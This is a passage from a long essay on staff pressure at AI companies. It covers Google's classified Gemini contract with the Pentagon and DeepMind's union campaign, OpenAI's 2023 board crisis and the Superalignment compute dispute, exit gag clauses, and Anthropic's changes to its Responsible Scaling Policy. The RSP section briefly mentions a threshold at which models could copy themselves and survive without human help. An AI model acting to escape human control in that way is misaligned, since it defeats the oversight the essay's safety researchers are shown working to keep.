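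The signed contract, reported on 27 April, allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It stated the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Google also had to help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asked. Bullock read this as an obligation to remove technical safeguards that got in the government's way, and he found no enforceable limit on surveillance like the one in OpenAI's contract.

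Google never announced the deal to its employees. Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. Kent Walker, the senior executive who had handled the aftermath of Maven, reportedly wrote the memo.

Earlier in the year, on 11 February, Google did withdraw from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey voice commands, after its entry had been among those selected. Bloomberg reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. Reviewers can recognise a drone swarm as a weapon, but a contract that allows any lawful purpose gives them no particular use to examine. Such a contract may therefore pass a review that would have stopped some of the projects it later supports.

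### The companies' case for military work

Elected governments are accountable for how they use force in a way that technology companies are not. If a supplier can forbid particular military operations, unelected executives are in effect making part of a country's defence policy. Microsoft's chief executive made much the same argument to protesting employees in 2019. The argument has become more persuasive since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Hassabis's remarks about a more dangerous world depend on it. A country whose best AI researchers refuse to help its armed forces may also become weaker than one whose researchers cannot refuse.

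Some objections to Google's contract also concern future systems more than current ones. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run on a weapon such as a drone, but he worried about the precedent for more capable systems. For now, most military use of Gemini may be ordinary office work and analysis, which few of the letter's signatories would find alarming.

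These arguments give a company strong reasons to work with the military, but weaker reasons to do so without enforceable limits, since Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon under such limits until the Pentagon demanded their removal. Turner admits, however, that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal. In April, Google realistically had to accept the terms or lose the contract, and a company that trusted the government to obey the law could reasonably accept them. Google could also have lobbied Congress to strengthen that law, as Turner suggests, whether or not it accepted the contract.

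### The union at DeepMind and Liguori's resignation

In May 2026 DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their representatives. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind had voted for the request. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise, apparently meaning a vote of all the staff concerned. The 98% is weak evidence of opinion among the 1,000 or more people the union wanted to represent unless we know how many members it had.

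The union's supporters wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries and to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. DeepMind staff in several countries were considering "research strikes", in which they would keep working but avoid anything likely to improve Gemini significantly. Such a strike would target Google's competitive position, and managers would struggle to prove it was happening, since research often fails to produce an improvement.

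Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service (LBC, *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*). Staff were to vote later in the year, but *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the vote had still not taken place on 1 December and that the group it covered had grown to about 1,200 people. Organisers hoped that more than half would take part. If just over half did, 301 votes would be enough to win.

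Google argues that recognition would let the union bargain over pay, hours and holidays but not over which customers the company serves. British law also generally protects strikes only when they concern employment matters such as pay, conditions and duties. A strike for the right to refuse certain work would probably qualify more easily than a strike to cancel the Pentagon contract. But a right to refuse would not by itself stop the work, because Google could assign it to other employees, as Microsoft could when it offered to move objectors to other teams.

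A separate agreement in November has caused some confusion about how much Google has agreed to. It allows another union, Prospect, to meet and recruit Google's British staff (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). It covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, and it does not commit Google to bargain with anyone. Google said it signed to comply with a new employment law (UA.News, *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*).

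Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had used AI to make electricity grids more efficient, helped organise the DeepMind campaign and a demonstration outside the London office in February. She stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon contract broke, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October, saying that petitions had not been enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she told The Intercept.

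Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that AI companies "cannot afford strikes". She is probably right that a strike by the people who run Gemini would have worried Google more than another letter, but it is unclear whether enough of them would have joined. About 250 people had signed the petition to Dean, which was far easier than striking, and Liguori herself said that many of her colleagues disagreed with her about military work.

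Her resignation did produce one change, to Google's contracts. On 21 October she told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned over military work and had complained about the clause through formal channels in September without result, published it the same day. Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google then removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts. By December it was considering amending existing ones, Steinhorn reported.

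Google gave up very little, because British law already voids such clauses where they would stop whistleblowers from making protected disclosures. Publicity still led Google to make this concession within days, which an internal complaint had not done. This made future criticism safer, but the military contracts did not change.

### Why 2018 did not repeat itself

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini contract, 2026 |
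|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main letter | about 4,600 at most | about 1,000 |
| Share of the workforce | about 5% | about 0.5% |
| What staff asked for | cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | refuse all classified military work |
| Time between the news and Google's decision | about three months | days, after two months of earlier campaigning |
| Google's decision | let the contract expire | signed |

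The contract's value explains very little. In 2025 the Pentagon offered Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Alphabet's revenue that year was more than $400 billion, so the full $200 million would have been about 0.05% of it. Google could have done without the money as easily as in 2018.

Google had much more to fear from the government. After Maven, the Pentagon found another contractor, but in 2026 it tried to blacklist Anthropic, which had refused its terms. If similar treatment had cost Google only 1% of its annual revenue, it would have lost about $4 billion, twenty times the maximum value of such an agreement. Google was also fighting antitrust cases brought by the US government. Nobody at Google could have known in April that Anthropic would go on to thrive.

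No public document shows that Google's executives considered this threat, and the company had been moving towards military work before the threat was made. Google accepted Israel's terms for Nimbus in 2021 and dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons a year before the ultimatum. Government pressure probably gave Google far more to lose by refusing in 2026, but the company might have signed without that pressure.

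Rivals' willingness to take military work also mattered, though not in the way the letter writers feared. Other companies were willing to take over Maven in 2018, but Google left anyway. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's, which made Google's decision look normal and spread the criticism across the industry. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought Google was hoping people had moved on after the anger at OpenAI.

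Organising had also become harder, according to Laura Nolan, who blamed layoffs and cost-cutting as well as the closure of internal mailing lists after Maven. A poor job market could easily explain why fewer ordinary engineers signed. It is a weaker explanation for DeepMind's researchers, since Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people.

The Nimbus dismissals may have frightened some employees, and Liguori said people feared retaliation. They had the opposite effect on her. She first learned about Nimbus because Google had dismissed people for protesting against it, and she later became an organiser. Nobody has measured which reaction was more common.

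Staff opinion may also have changed, which would fit the weaker resistance that Reis had noted in 2025. Liguori said that many of her DeepMind colleagues believed the West had to defend itself against Russia and China, but that there was broad agreement on Anthropic's two limits. If she is right, the call for an end to all classified work in the letter to Pichai went further than many employees wanted. A demand for enforceable limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons might have drawn many more signatures, but Google would still have had to put it to the Pentagon, which had just punished Anthropic for insisting on the same limits.

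## Staff pressure at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, OpenAI's board, whose job was to hold the company to its mission, dismissed the chief executive. About 97% of employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Their main demand was his return, which OpenAI granted the next day. By comparison, at most 5% of Google's employees had signed the letter against Project Maven. Much smaller groups of current and former OpenAI staff later asked for more safety research, freedom to criticise the company and continued nonprofit control, and they won far less.

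### The threat that brought Sam Altman back

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI in 2023. Its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and investors had no vote in choosing them. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board, and Brockman then quit the company.

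The directors thought they could not supervise a chief executive they didn't believe; they were not trying to stop a particular model. One of them, Tasha McCauley, testified about this in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

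The directors told employees very little of this at the time. McCauley said that she and other directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling staff to tell them there had been "an evil coup". The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter to the board by the end of Monday. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quoted them as writing that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Their conditions for staying were that the directors reinstate both men, appoint new independent directors and resign.

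Microsoft's job offers made this threat far more believable than most. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered on Sunday to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and another Microsoft executive promised to match their pay. Employees could leave and keep working together at a company that already supplied OpenAI's computers. In the earlier rule, q was unusually high and L was close to the value of the whole company.

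Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other shareholders. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. The Information reported that the price valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion comes to about $1.3 million each, though the real average was probably lower because other shareholders could sell too.

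Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* cites this equity as one reason most employees preferred the more commercial version of OpenAI. Many also liked Altman, and the directors had not explained themselves. Helen Toner, another director, later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. As more employees signed, a missing name also became easier to notice. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how many signatories would have moved to Microsoft, but OpenAI would have struggled to survive losing even a third of them.

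Investors pressed the board at the same time. According to The Irish Times, Thrive led the investors' effort to bring Altman back, and venture capital funds were exploring legal action. Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI and backed Altman wherever he ended up. The investors and the employees strengthened each other's position. Without the staff letter, Microsoft would have gained a few executives and OpenAI could have carried on. Microsoft's offer of jobs meant the employees didn't have to find work separately, although rivals were already trying to recruit them.

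At first the directors were willing to test whether staff would leave. A nonprofit board could in principle let its company collapse if that served the mission. But staff who moved to Microsoft would have continued the same research without a nonprofit board overseeing them. If the directors had held out, they would have lost their influence without slowing AI development.

Late on Tuesday they agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, who had apologised for his part in the dismissal and signed the staff letter, left the board along with Toner and McCauley. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed on. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Plans for the share sale soon resumed.

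In March 2024 a law firm's inquiry concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. He was still running OpenAI in late 2026. The inquiry never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced.

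What staff demanded also served their financial interests and those of investors. Staff showed that OpenAI could not function if nearly everyone refused to work for the people in charge. A request to delay a dangerous model would lack most of what made this threat effective, because a delay could lower the value of employees' shares and investors would probably oppose it.

A threat to leave seems to have worked once against OpenAI's financial interests, when the company was much smaller. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes The New Yorker's account of an early fundraising idea known internally as the "countries plan". Executives discussed getting governments to compete to fund OpenAI, so that any country that refused would fear falling behind. Page Hedley, a policy adviser, was appalled, and executives dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought that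 losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the danger of a war between great powers.

Brockman says the plan was never serious. If he is right, OpenAI gave up little. But OpenAI was then a young nonprofit with few researchers and no product, so it had good reason to worry about even a handful of resignations.

### Computing power for the Superalignment team

Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman came back, so the Superalignment team, one of the company's safety teams, lost its most influential supporter. He and Jan Leike had led the team since July 2023. Its task was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Safety researchers have to compete with product teams for compute, the processing power of the chips that train and run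 AI models.

Leike later told The New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, executives worried enough about losing safety-minded researchers to promise them resources potentially worth more than a billion dollars, although promising those resources cost much less than delivering them.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, even though it was using far less than the promised 20%. According to The New Yorker, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told Leike to stop pressing the issue because the commitment had never been realistic.

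The promise was also too vague for the team to enforce. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units a year for four years, or 20 units in total. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned which, or whether it might get only 1 or 2 units a year for the first three years and the rest in the fourth.

The New Yorker's sources said the team actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. If OpenAI's total had doubled to 200 units by then, the team was getting 2 to 4 units a year. That is less than the 5 a year it would have received from an even split of 20 units, but it is consistent with a plan to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. The team ended before then, so no one could find out whether OpenAI would have provided the rest.

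OpenAI had also written in 2023 that it expected "many teams to contribute" to the work. In August 2024, after US senators asked about the promise, Altman described it as 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. That description made the promise much easier to keep, because OpenAI could count the safety testing it already did on its products.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, though another said it had existed from the start. The team's members had little leverage except resigning. William Saunders left in February 2024 and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April, according to the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador. Sutskever announced his departure in May. Leike resigned the same week and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, which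 former OpenAI researchers had founded.

OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs, although the researchers had asked for more resources. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that the company was folding the work into its broader research.

Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more open to the change, although he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside a model's developers may influence it earlier than a separate team could. But without their own team, they have no budget to defend when a product needs the same chips.

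OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee eleven days after Leike published his criticism, probably in part because of the departures. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee would have authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

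The committee's power to hold back a release is more useful than any power the Superalignment team had. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever used it, because Kolter declined to say when the Associated Press asked him in 2025.

Safety staff kept leaving, and by August 2024 nearly half of those working on the long-term risks of AGI had gone, Kokotajlo estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Later that year the company dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Campbell, a member of the team, could not find another job at OpenAI doing the work she cared about, and she left. OpenAI had created a mission alignment team in September 2024, but it later disbanded that team too and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

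The safety researcher Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. He said AI companies were in "a really bad equilibrium", because even a responsible company had to speed up when others cut corners. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Beatrice Nolan, 2025) reported that on the same day, Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases in response to a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had just launched. Adler's resignation had no visible effect on OpenAI's plans.

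The Superalignment researchers' demand for compute conflicted with OpenAI's commercial interests, since the company could use the same chips to train or run products. The departures made OpenAI's broken promise public and probably gave the company a reason to strengthen its oversight of releases, but they did not get the team the compute it had been promised.

### Agreements that put earned shares at risk

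Many people who left OpenAI said little about why, and their exit agreements gave them a strong reason to stay quiet. Employees normally keep their vested shares whatever they say after leaving, but those leaving OpenAI had to sign a separation agreement or forfeit theirs. The agreement barred them from criticising the company or revealing this ban, and OpenAI could take back their shares if they did either.

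A researcher with $2 million in vested equity was therefore free to resign, but could lose all of it by giving one critical interview afterward. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing vested equity.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. The New York Times later valued the equity he was risking at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. His refusal also helped other former employees, because he could speak openly about the agreement while those who had signed it could not mention it.

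Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024, the day Leike criticised OpenAI's safety culture. Altman said he had not known about the provision on vested equity and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Altman could have signed them without reading the details, but in a 2025 court filing former employees accused him of lying about what he knew.

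Within a week of the first Vox article, OpenAI wrote to former employees promising not to cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, except where the company had also agreed not to criticize them. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let former employees take part in share sales on the same terms as current staff. OpenAI was unlisted, so former employees had few other chances to sell.

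OpenAI gave up very little. The changes delayed no product and cost no revenue, although executives lost a useful way to keep critics quiet. The executives probably moved so fast because current employees owned the same kind of equity. The demand went against the company's interest in secrecy, but it served the financial interests of nearly everyone who worked there. Even employees with no interest in AI safety had good reason to want their savings protected.

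OpenAI's terms were hard to defend once outsiders could read them, and the company lost little by dropping them. The same was true of the lifetime ban on criticism that Google stopped enforcing in October 2026. The release also had lasting effects, because former employees went on to criticise OpenAI openly and give evidence about it in court.

### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the Vox article, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, and none of the seven still worked at OpenAI. The letter had far fewer signatories than the one demanding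 Altman's return, which 747 people had signed seven months earlier.

The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They asked the companies for four commitments.

| Request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity | Largely granted, mostly before the letter |
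| Give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly granted, through an anonymous hotline |
| Let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets | Partly granted, mainly for former staff |
| Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No public commitment |

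The anonymous hotline was a limited step, because employees may doubt that their employer will keep their names secret, and the signatories also wanted concerns to reach people outside the company. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and a 2025 California law required large AI developers to offer some staff an anonymous internal channel.

OpenAI had understandable reasons not to accept the request about confidential information. An employee would have to judge for herself whether the other channels had failed, and she might publish details that helped a rival or someone planning an attack. But without the requested promise, people who thought a company was hiding a danger could describe it only in general terms.

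Platformer criticised the campaigners for this. It found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some staff thought that Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before testing it properly, which Microsoft denied.

Later reporting supported the complaint. The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Microsoft had released an early version of the technology in India without completing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned this to the board during many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, said the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". The public learned so little about it in 2024 probably partly because of confidentiality.

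The letter seems to have had even less effect at DeepMind, where the lifetime ban was still in researchers' contracts more than two years later. At OpenAI, its effect is hard to separate from that of the row over equity, which had already led the company to make the most important of the four commitments. The signatories were again asking for changes that went against the company's interests, and OpenAI granted the ones that least harmed those interests.

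### Former employees and the fight over nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company but would no longer control it. Investors wanted a simpler structure without the existing cap on their profits, and had made some of their funding conditional on the change. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

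Opponents who wanted to stop the restructuring altogether were therefore asking OpenAI to risk about $20 billion. Asking it to keep nonprofit control within a new structure would put much less money at risk, if investors would accept that.

Twelve former employees, among them Kokotajlo, Saunders, Campbell and Adler, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. They argued that the nonprofit would violate the mission they had joined for if it gave up control. They also told the court that OpenAI's leaders had used the promise of nonprofit control to recruit and reassure staff. Some early employees had taken large pay cuts to work at OpenAI, according to The New Yorker.

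Later that month about ten former employees, along with Nobel laureates and law professors, published an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", in which they asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. Hedley, who had objected to the countries plan years earlier, helped to organise the letter.

Those officials had legal power that the former employees lacked. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation based in California, and the attorneys general in both states supervise charities. They can go to court if a charity transfers its assets for less than they are worth or abandons its purpose. OpenAI could not complete its plan without legal risk while either attorney general objected. The former employees could tell them what executives had promised inside the company.

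On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. He did not single out former employees. Delaware's attorney general had told the court in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan, more than three months before the former employees filed their brief. Musk, Meta and dozens of California charities had also objected.

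The two states would therefore almost certainly have examined the restructuring without help from former staff. The brief and the letter gave them first-hand evidence that people had relied on the promise of nonprofit control, and the publicity made it harder for them to approve the plan quietly. The evidence and publicity were probably useful, but no official has publicly said that they changed the outcome. A year earlier, when no public authority could force OpenAI to act, many of the same people had complained about computing power and safety staffing and had achieved very little.

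OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The Safety and Security Committee stays under the Foundation and can halt the release of a model. Both attorneys general obtained these terms before agreeing not to oppose the plan.

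Investors also got most of what they wanted, including ordinary shares with no cap on profits, and SoftBank went ahead with its full investment. Keeping nonprofit control therefore cost OpenAI much less than $20 billion. It was still a real concession, because under the company's original plan the Foundation would have had no power to remove directors.

How much that power matters depends on whether the Foundation would use it. The New Yorker reported that all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people ran the business and supervised it. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, according to The Mendocino Voice. The jury rejected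 Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether the nonprofit got a fair deal.

The former employees were opposing commercial pressure, and any who still held OpenAI shares were also arguing against their own financial interests. They helped preserve on paper the kind of authority that directors had used in November 2023, but current employees could still make it very hard to use. If the Foundation's directors dismissed a popular chief executive again, they might receive another letter from nearly the whole staff, whose shares would by then be worth far more than in 2023.

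## Anthropic, a company founded by researchers who left over safety

Seven former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021 and still control it. At OpenAI, staff who wanted more caution had to persuade executives who could refuse. Anthropic's founders can make these decisions themselves, so the company's record is the best available test of whether worried researchers keep a safety promise when it costs the company money.

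### Why the founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped lead its work on the language model GPT-3 before resigning at the end of 2020. Anthropic's seven founders had grown disillusioned with Sam Altman's leadership, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), while Gulf News describes them as defectors worried about AI safety. The two accounts are compatible, since people who think AI could cause a catastrophe will care a lot about whether they trust the person in charge of it. In a 2024 podcast interview, Amodei said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

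This exit harmed OpenAI far more than an ordinary resignation would have. Anthropic's founders left as a group, took their knowledge of how to train large models with them, and built a rival that now outsells OpenAI. But their departure doesn't seem to have made OpenAI more careful, since its disputes over the Superalignment team's computing power and over exit agreements came later.

The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation and set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shields cautious executives from impatient investors. These arrangements offer less protection if the executives themselves become less cautious. For example, the board can approve changes to Anthropic's main safety policy after consulting the Trust, which cannot veto them.

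### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's founders believed that a company could do more for safety by building the most capable models than by criticising from outside. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, described three ways this could happen to Wiblin in 2025. The company can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract staff by behaving responsibly, which pushes rivals to improve to keep their own. And it can use its own models to find out how dangerous AI is and tell everyone else.

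Karnofsky compared this with campaigns for farm animals that his former employer, Open Philanthropy, had funded. Campaigners asked grocers and fast food companies to buy only cage-free eggs, and many agreed after a handful of protesters turned up. Perhaps half or more of the pledges held. He stressed that the campaigns worked because the change was cheap for the companies, and that the aim was to make the situation better, not good. By his account, then, this method suits inexpensive precautions, and his comparison gives little reason to expect rivals to copy a decision to stop training.

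Anthropic once held back a model and may have given up a large commercial advantage by doing so. It wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic ended its restraint a few months later, when it began selling access to Claude. Nobody can know whether Claude would have caught on in the same way if Anthropic had released it earlier.

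### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling risks of catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rules sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model at level 2 showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model at level 3 would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could carry out some of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger security and protections against misuse.

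Anthropic (2023) said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their capabilities grew faster than it could build these protections. It planned to test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It wanted the tests to detect warning signs at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that point were 60 units, for example, the warning signs should be detectable from 10. A model tested just below 10 would pass, but the next test would come just below 40, leaving time to stop before 60.

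Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, in which case it would consult governments. It rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because accepting it would start a "race to the bottom". Later that year, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and noted that the company was adopting the rules unilaterally.

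The policy made Anthropic activate the level 3 protections in May 2025, including software that screens what users ask and what Claude answers for help with biological and chemical weapons. The company says it did this at reasonable cost. It also found parts of its own rules hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) lists its past lapses, including one round of tests that finished three days late and another that could not establish the sixfold safety margin. Also in May 2025, the company narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Nothing on the public record shows that the policy ever forced Anthropic to pause.

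### The condition on competitors

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the unilateral promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as models able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

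| Situation when Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | pause | delay while the lead is significant |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | pause | delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | pause | no promise to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic promises to hold back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second promise is close to the conditional pledge that could in theory let companies slow down together, but it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful. If even one of them is careless, the promise no longer binds Anthropic. In a field with several leading companies, the situation in the third row is the most likely of the three.

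Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company also said that its tests had given ambiguous results (Anthropic, 2026). Claude now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped. And some of the protections needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research group RAND had found that the strongest standard for protecting models from theft was "currently not possible".

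PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement that Firstpost reproduces, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Companies seldom admit that rivals have pushed them into weakening a safety commitment, so these statements are unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure. When it gave up the promise, Anthropic also acknowledged in the policy that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to choose between keeping the promise and keeping up with competitors.

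GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company was not lowering any protection already in place, although GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative". Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals are just as dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

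Anthropic changed some wording in response to criticism. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the promises did not cover. An employee who wants a delay can quote that sentence to an executive, but the executive can consider a pause, decide against it and still have followed the policy.

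The policy gives Anthropic's staff some protections that OpenAI and Google employees had to fight for. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised to share the complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. By July it had narrowed this to complete reports for at least 200 employees and lightly edited copies for the rest. There are good security reasons to limit access, but staff who can't read the full evidence are less able to challenge a decision based on it.

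### How staff and critics reacted

Some Anthropic employees had evidently believed that the original promise was binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about version 3.0 on the forum LessWrong, conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that the company was responsible for this. One commenter replied that employees had told him the promise was binding "on more than a dozen occasions", usually when he complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities. He is an outside critic describing private conversations, but his account is specific. If he is right, employees used the promise to defend their employer, and people may have joined or stayed because of it.

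Anthropic's staff do not appear to have organised publicly against the change. Many probably accepted the reasoning, which closely resembles Karnofsky's argument that rivals would welcome a unilateral slowdown. Others may have objected internally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi thought the company was giving up on hard commitments altogether and would now release a model whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still credited it with admitting this openly instead of quietly rewriting the rules just before a launch.

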